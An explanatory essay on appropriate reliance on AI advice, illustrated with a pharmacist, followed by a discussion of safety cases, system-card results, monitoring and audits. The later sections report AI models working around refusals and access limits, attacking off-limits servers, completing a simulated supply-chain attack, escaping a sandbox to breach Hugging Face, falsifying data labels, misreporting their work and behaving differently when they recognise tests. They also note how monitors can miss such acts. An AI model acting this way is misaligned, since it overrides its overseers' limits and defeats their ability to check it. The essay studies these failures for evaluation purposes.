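A threshold can determine which doses the pharmacist reviews, but she still has to accept or reject each one. The software can show her a confidence score or an explanation, but whether these help depends on how people respond to them, so researchers have to test them in experiments with users.

### What appropriate reliance means

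Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Suppose the system suggests 100 doses, of which 80 are right. The pharmacist decides correctly when she accepts a right dose or rejects a wrong one. The table shows her decisions with no display and with two imaginary ones:

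| | Right doses accepted | Right doses rejected | Wrong doses accepted | Wrong doses rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 72 |
| Display A | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 77 |
| Display B | 68 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 84 |

Only display B makes her more selective. With display A, she accepts 95 suggestions instead of 68, so her trust has apparently risen, along with her accuracy. But she now accepts 95% of the right doses and 95% of the wrong ones, so she no longer distinguishes between them and would do better by accepting everything. Her accuracy improved only because most of the advice was good. If the system were right half the time, the same change in habits would cut her correct decisions from about 68% to 50%.

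Many studies measure how people feel about a display. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase of a response by its factuality score, and they found such responses easier to check. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 196 people to test whether they trusted objectively better machine-learning systems more. People might rate display A very highly, but ratings like these don't show whether someone would reject a particular wrong answer.

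### Confidence in colours, numbers and words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They gave eight hard medical questions to each of 192 people in the US who didn't work in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

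A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole response, a diagram showing its stated uncertainty about each reasoning step, or text with lower token probabilities marked in darker red.

| Display | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
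| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The shaded words had the same kind of effect as display A. They raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, an odds ratio of 1.62 after adjusting for differences between people and questions. But participants accepted about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong responses, so their accuracy didn't improve. None of the displays changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

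Participants who saw the diagram clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they used the diagram to judge the response instead of consulting outside sources. For the pharmacist, the diagram would be a poor substitute for those sources, because its figures come from the model she is trying to check.

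These results leave open whether people can use a good confidence score. The researchers deliberately didn't select responses for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and such estimates are often overconfident. The method of estimating uncertainty also differed across the three displays, so the level of detail may not explain the differences between them.

More informative confidence scores can improve people's decisions even when the AI's advice is no more accurate. In the experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all the AI advisers were right 66% of the time, but they differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. For each 0.1 increase in AUROC, a measure of this separation, the odds that a participant would beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's rose by about half. Participants' accuracy relative to the better of those two rose by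 about two percentage points.

A badly calibrated confidence score can do harm because users may not notice the miscalibration. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one.

Expressing uncertainty in words can work as well as giving a number. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but…") was less effective. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people's confidence in an answer also rose with the level of confidence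 its wording expressed (low, medium or high). A model that hedged every answer would lose this benefit, since users would have no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Even when a display makes the pharmacist more accurate, the pharmacy might get better decisions from her alone or from the system alone. Researchers use the term "synergy" when a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone.

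Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.35 would mean scoring 3.5 points lower.

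An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much that average depended on who was stronger. The combination did better than people alone when people were stronger (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

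A person can make a stronger system's results worse by overruling it too often. Suppose the pharmacist alone gets 70 of 100 doses right, the system gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. She is right and the system wrong on 14 doses, while the system is right and she is wrong on 24. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the pair gets 70 right, ten fewer than the system alone. The pair could get 94 right, but only if she could always tell which of them was right.

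Results varied greatly between experiments, so the negative average can't predict what would happen in a particular pharmacy. Only 171 of the 1,955 experiments measured the AI alone. When the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their two scores is partly luck, so comparing the combination with that score makes it look slightly worse than it is. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks of 30 papers at each stage as small. However, the earlier analysis didn't use AI agents and covered almost entirely different studies, so its similar result makes the overall finding more credible.

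Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests an alternative to having a person approve or reject every answer. For example, the system could search a patient's record for interacting drugs, and the pharmacist could decide what to do about them.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance and have sometimes increased it, even though an explanation ought to help the pharmacist notice bad reasoning. *I'm Not Sure, But…* cites five papers from 2020 to 2022 for this finding. Vaccaro and colleagues report larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself. But this could be the same effect as in display A, because accepting more advice improves accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

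One possible reason is that people judge explanations by their appearance. UC Irvine reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which even fabricated or irrelevant references raised people's trust, though trust usually fell once people checked them. People can use quality scores in a similar way. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), 12 participants chose between pairs of model responses and, when they could see how many quality criteria each response violated, tended to pick the one with fewer violations, which the paper calls a fast but unreliable heuristic.

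Another account is that people decide whether checking the AI's advice is worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes that participants solved with advice from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. On this account, an explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer easier to detect. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue that explanations rarely do this, which would explain why they seldom help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

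Suppose the system recommends 300 mg for a child and explains that it multiplied 15 mg per kilogram by a weight of 20 kg. The pharmacist can quickly check the multiplication and compare the weight with the prescription, though she still has to know or look up the correct dose per kilogram. If the explanation instead attributed 40% of the recommendation to the child's weight, it might describe the model accurately, but it wouldn't help her check the dose. Contradictions are also easy to detect, because noticing them may require no knowledge of the subject. When Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using a language model, inconsistencies in its explanations were among the features that affected how much they relied on it.

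People may also need practice to learn what a good explanation looks like. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the earlier meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

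| AI explanations | Feedback on the right answer | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Yes | No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The first row covers only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set varied only feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

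These accounts are compatible, and I find the evidence on feedback the most useful for practice. If persuasive appearance were the whole problem, feedback should help just as much without explanations, because participants could use it to learn to discount the AI's advice. A pharmacy could provide such feedback by having staff practise on past prescriptions with known correct doses. Feedback from ordinary work would be less useful, because the pharmacist may hear about a wrong dose weeks later or never.

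### Comparing trust with trustworthiness during use

Some users accept too much of an AI's output and others too little, so the same display won't suit everyone. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to detect which mistake a user is making. CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) estimates the system's trustworthiness, $M$, and the user's trust, $H$, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

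For $M$, it divides the evidence into a share that supports "trustworthy", a share that supports "untrustworthy" and an undecided share, then adds half the undecided share to the first. At the start, these shares were 0.85, 0 and 0.15, so $M$ was 0.925, which is the language model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. $H$ starts from a questionnaire. After each response, about 85% of its weight comes from whether the user accepted the response, and the rest comes from the user's ratings. The software then calculates

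$$\Delta = H - M$$

If $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software classifies the user as trusting too much and shows a warning to verify the output. If $\Delta$ is below the negative of that threshold, it shows a message that the system generally performs well.

In one session on a legal task, $H$ had reached 0.876 when a researcher introduced a flaw, which lowered $M$ from 0.730 to 0.492. The gap grew to 0.384, a clear case of excessive trust under the software's rule, but the participant hadn't yet seen the flawed response. After they rated it, their $H$ fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to 0.158.

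Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The sessions showed that the software can collect both estimates and respond to the gap between them while someone works, but they also exposed faults in the design. At the start of every session, the software classified the user as too distrustful, because the benchmark score was higher than anyone's initial trust. Users' estimated trust didn't change after 16 of the 25 flaws that researchers introduced. It also didn't change after the warning alone in 21 of 26 steps where the software had detected too much trust.

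The study did not validate either estimate. A hidden researcher, not the software, decided what counted as evidence for $M$ and how serious it was, and the formulas that convert these judgments into numbers are heuristic. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently established that $H$ and $M$ are comparable. They also did not test whether the warnings improve decisions. Corrections narrowed the gap all six times users appeared to trust too much, but the researchers counted each correction as evidence in the system's favour, which automatically raised $M$.

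Even accurate estimates wouldn't guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 doses right and the pharmacist accepts 90. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but she might have accepted all ten wrong doses and rejected ten right ones. The software would need evidence about individual answers to detect that.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to comparing trust with trustworthiness when nobody can say what the right answer is. In their example, a hiker follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter, but that path has no shelter, and she slips in a storm and injures her head. They argue that researchers have extended the comparison to such decisions without examining its assumptions, and they cite as one example *More Is Not Better*, a 2026 study by Victor Ojewale and colleagues of visual uncertainty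 cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions.

The objection matters little when the pharmacist can look up the correct dose, but it matters more when she and a frail patient have to decide whether the drug's benefits justify its side effects, which depends partly on what the patient wants. Benk and Sokol propose that AI should help people work out their goals and options before it recommends a choice, but they don't test whether this leads to better decisions.

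## What evidence decides whether a system is deployed?

The pharmacist decides about one dose at a time, but someone first has to decide whether the pharmacy should use the system. Developers make a similar decision before releasing a system, and either buyers or developers may later have to decide whether to withdraw it. All of them need evidence about how the system will behave on cases nobody has tested.

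### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and researchers are now debating how to adapt them to the most capable AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to development, including training, as well as to deployment.

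A safety case starts with a claim that defines "safe enough". The argument breaks this claim into smaller steps, and each step needs its own evidence. A critic can then see which test each conclusion depends on, which is hard to tell from a list of benchmark scores.

Suppose the pharmacy wants an assistant that compares each new prescription with the patient's hospital discharge letter, then either clears the prescription or refers it to a pharmacist. The pharmacy claims that fewer than 1 in 200 cleared prescriptions will contain a mismatch with the letter if it uses this version of the assistant on typed letters from local hospitals.

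| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant rarely clears a mismatch | Behavioural test on 1,000 past prescriptions with known answers |
| It refers doubtful cases | Confidence scores, with a threshold set on other prescriptions |
| A second check catches some of the remaining mismatches | Probe on hidden states, tested on planted mismatches |
| Pharmacists handle referred cases correctly | Trial in which pharmacists review cases with known answers |
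| The assistant will behave in use as it did in the test | No direct evidence |

In the test, the assistant clears 800 prescriptions and refers 200. If none of the 800 contains a mismatch, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.37%, which is below the limit of 0.5%. One missed mismatch would raise the bound to 0.59%, and the test would no longer support the claim.

The claim also doesn't show that the assistant catches mismatches. If only 1 in 250 prescriptions contains a mismatch, an assistant that cleared every prescription would meet the limit. The pharmacy therefore needs a second claim about the share of mismatches the assistant catches, and a test with enough mismatches to support it.

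The probe's contribution is hard to measure if the assistant missed nothing in the test, because there are then no misses to try it on. The team can plant mismatches, but these may be easier to detect than real ones. It would be safer to run the probe as an extra check without counting it towards the 0.5%.

The last step has no direct evidence because the test can't cover what happens after it. A hospital may change its letters, the supplier may update the model, or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The pharmacy can put off relying on this step by having pharmacists read every letter for three months, whatever the assistant decides, but it has to rely on the step once they stop.

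### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It usually contains much of the evidence that a safety case would need. OpenAI concluded in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its behaviour better matched what people intended. These are some of the results, with one from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the last row:

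| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around an access error or policy warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
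| Completing a simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results come from behavioural tests and, for the simulated coding work, from a monitor that read the model's chain of thought. None comes from Astra's hidden states. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on them. The comparisons support the claim that Astra improved on its predecessor in several situations, but they don't show that it is safe enough. Astra still bypassed 19% of the warnings, though mostly in low-stakes situations and without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in deployment.

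The simulated coding work is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model write the next turn. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's reasoning mentioned that the run might be a test more often (9.6% of runs versus 2.8%), but the difference in flagged runs remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model mentioned this.

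However, the monitor may have missed more in Astra's runs, because Astra's reasoning is less incriminating. If, hypothetically, it caught 80% of serious cases in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs but only 40% in Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85. The flag counts alone can't rule this out. This weakens OpenAI's case for release. OpenAI justifies weaker monitoring by citing Astra's better alignment results, but some of those results depend on the monitoring. The tests that record whether the model attacked a server or bypassed a refusal don't have this problem.

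The supply-chain result supports the opposite conclusion. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. UK AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation, with internet access apparently left on by accident. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates in the table and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. In one comparison in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

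Both findings can be correct because the tests put the model in different situations. The claim "Astra stays within its authorised scope" would be too broad for a safety case based on this evidence. It would have to specify how clearly the user states the limits and which safeguards are running.

Developers can also use internal activations to test the step for which the pharmacy had no direct evidence. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test. They reported in the system card that some of these changes increased misbehaviour. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better than it was, although suppressing a representation can have other effects too.

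### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it told users about the work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both.

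According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists past obstacles may also persist when the obstacle is a limit it should respect. An average score across all three qualities could have hidden the decline.

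The reported reasons for the decision all concern the model's behaviour. This shows that behavioural evidence can be enough to stop a release even when it would not be enough to justify one, because a test failure is a real failure, but a model that passes may still fail in other settings. Jain gave no scores or thresholds in the statement CBS News quotes, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test.

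OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model, look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour and train the model further, rewarding the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If that training uses situations much like those in the failed tests, OpenAI will need new tests to find out whether the model also behaves better in other situations.

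### Where developers use internal activations

OpenAI uses activations to monitor models while they run. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The whole monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computation it monitored.

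NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises a four-layer system that OpenAI had described by 29 October. Activation probes first flag as many risks as possible, even if this causes false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged activity, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This sample has only a 5% chance of including any single event that the probes miss, but a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 independent misses. It also lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss.

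The largest reinforcement-learning runs and OpenAI's internal coding traffic go directly to the language model for review, without passing through the probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The evidence about this activity therefore comes from reading what the model being reviewed wrote and did.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The engineers knew about this incident when they built the system, so the replay is weaker evidence than a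 new incident would be.

In a new incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A safety case that relied on monitoring would therefore need separate evidence that the monitoring detects incidents and that the developer can stop the model in time.

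Before redeploying an internal model built for long tasks, OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

### Safety cases for training

A model can cause harm before anyone releases it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover how developers should align, contain and monitor a model in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them:

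- Stop a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit allows.
- Keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought.
- Store transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- Pause a run automatically when a serious alert occurs.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

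Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. In research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring, and it thinks models should train without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the safety argument has to rely more on alignment, which is the hardest step to support and matters most at release.

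On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor their models. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

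### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. People overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act doesn't specify a minimum accuracy or a test of whether overseers catch errors.

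These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows officially recognised standards is presumed to comply, so the standards could supply measures that the Act leaves out.

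Under NIST's voluntary framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, and document any risks they can't measure. The pharmacy could document such a risk by stating that the last step of its safety case has no direct evidence.

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025), published by the European Defence Agency, defines dozens of properties and suggests metrics for many of them. For reliability, it lists performance on familiar, slightly altered and unfamiliar data, along with calibration and resistance to attack. But it gives no metric for 15 entries, including predictability, certification and observability (defined as how well someone can infer a system's internal states from its outputs).

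| Source | Property | Measure | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy | Declared by the provider | "Appropriate" |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight | None | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system |
| NIST | Validity and reliability | Chosen by the organisation | Chosen by the organisation |
| TAID Working Group | Reliability | Five kinds of test | None |
| TAID Working Group | Availability | Share of time the system is working | None |
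| TAID Working Group | Predictability | None | None |

A rule can often reasonably omit a threshold, because the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error does, which a general rule can't specify in advance. Omitting the measure is more serious. If a rule requires predictability without saying how to measure it, nobody can show that a system lacks it. Naming a method doesn't always provide a measure. For interpretability, the defence guidance refers readers to LIME, which produces explanations but doesn't test whether they are faithful.

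### How practitioners establish trust

Organisations already use AI without settled measures of trustworthiness, and they justify it in different ways. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields including defence, banking, aviation and government in March and April 2026 about generative AI in software engineering. One practitioner, who works on driver assistance, aims for a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour. Another described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation.

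Bosch and colleagues found four ways organisations establish trust: operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. The pharmacy could use all four. It might gain operational trust from months of supervised use, and engineering trust from specifying and testing each part of the software. Its upper bound of 0.37% is statistical evidence. For containment, the pharmacy could allow the assistant to clear prescriptions but never change them.

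Statistical evidence alone can't show that the driver-assistance system meets its target, because that would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Containment can limit the harm even when nobody knows the failure rate. It gives the pharmacy some protection if the untested last step of its safety case is false.

The interviewers also propose that trustworthiness depends on how well an organisation's safeguards match the authority it gives its AI. Too much authority for the safeguards in place creates risk, while too little causes needless delay. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They chose interviewees for variety, so the study can't show how common each approach is.

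### What outside auditors can see

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in the conclusion, so outsiders need enough access to challenge that conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

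That is a large improvement, but Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo couldn't compare Astra's test awareness with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it lacked access to Sol's chain of thought.

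Access to the chain of thought also cannot replace access to hidden states, because an auditor who reads the chain of thought could miss covert underperformance, as OpenAI's monitors did. With white-box access, an auditor could test the developer's probes on new cases or repeat Anthropic's experiment on test recognition. The developer would not have to hand over the weights, because the auditor could run approved code on the developer's computers.

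Such access helps auditors only if their tools work, and in AuditBench an investigating agent did better with black-box tools than with white-box ones. Auditors may sometimes learn more from the developer's records. Checking the 34 serious flags in Astra's coding work would require the flagged runs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, including the reasoning and tool calls. Auditors would need to measure perplexity themselves to compare laboratories by it, because OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and, as InfoCom reports, third parties can't verify them.

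Pressure for outside checks is growing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for external evaluation of the industry's models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed the idea. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. An auditor's independence will depend partly on who controls its access to the model and who can block publication of its findings. OpenAI, for example, had the power to block METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.
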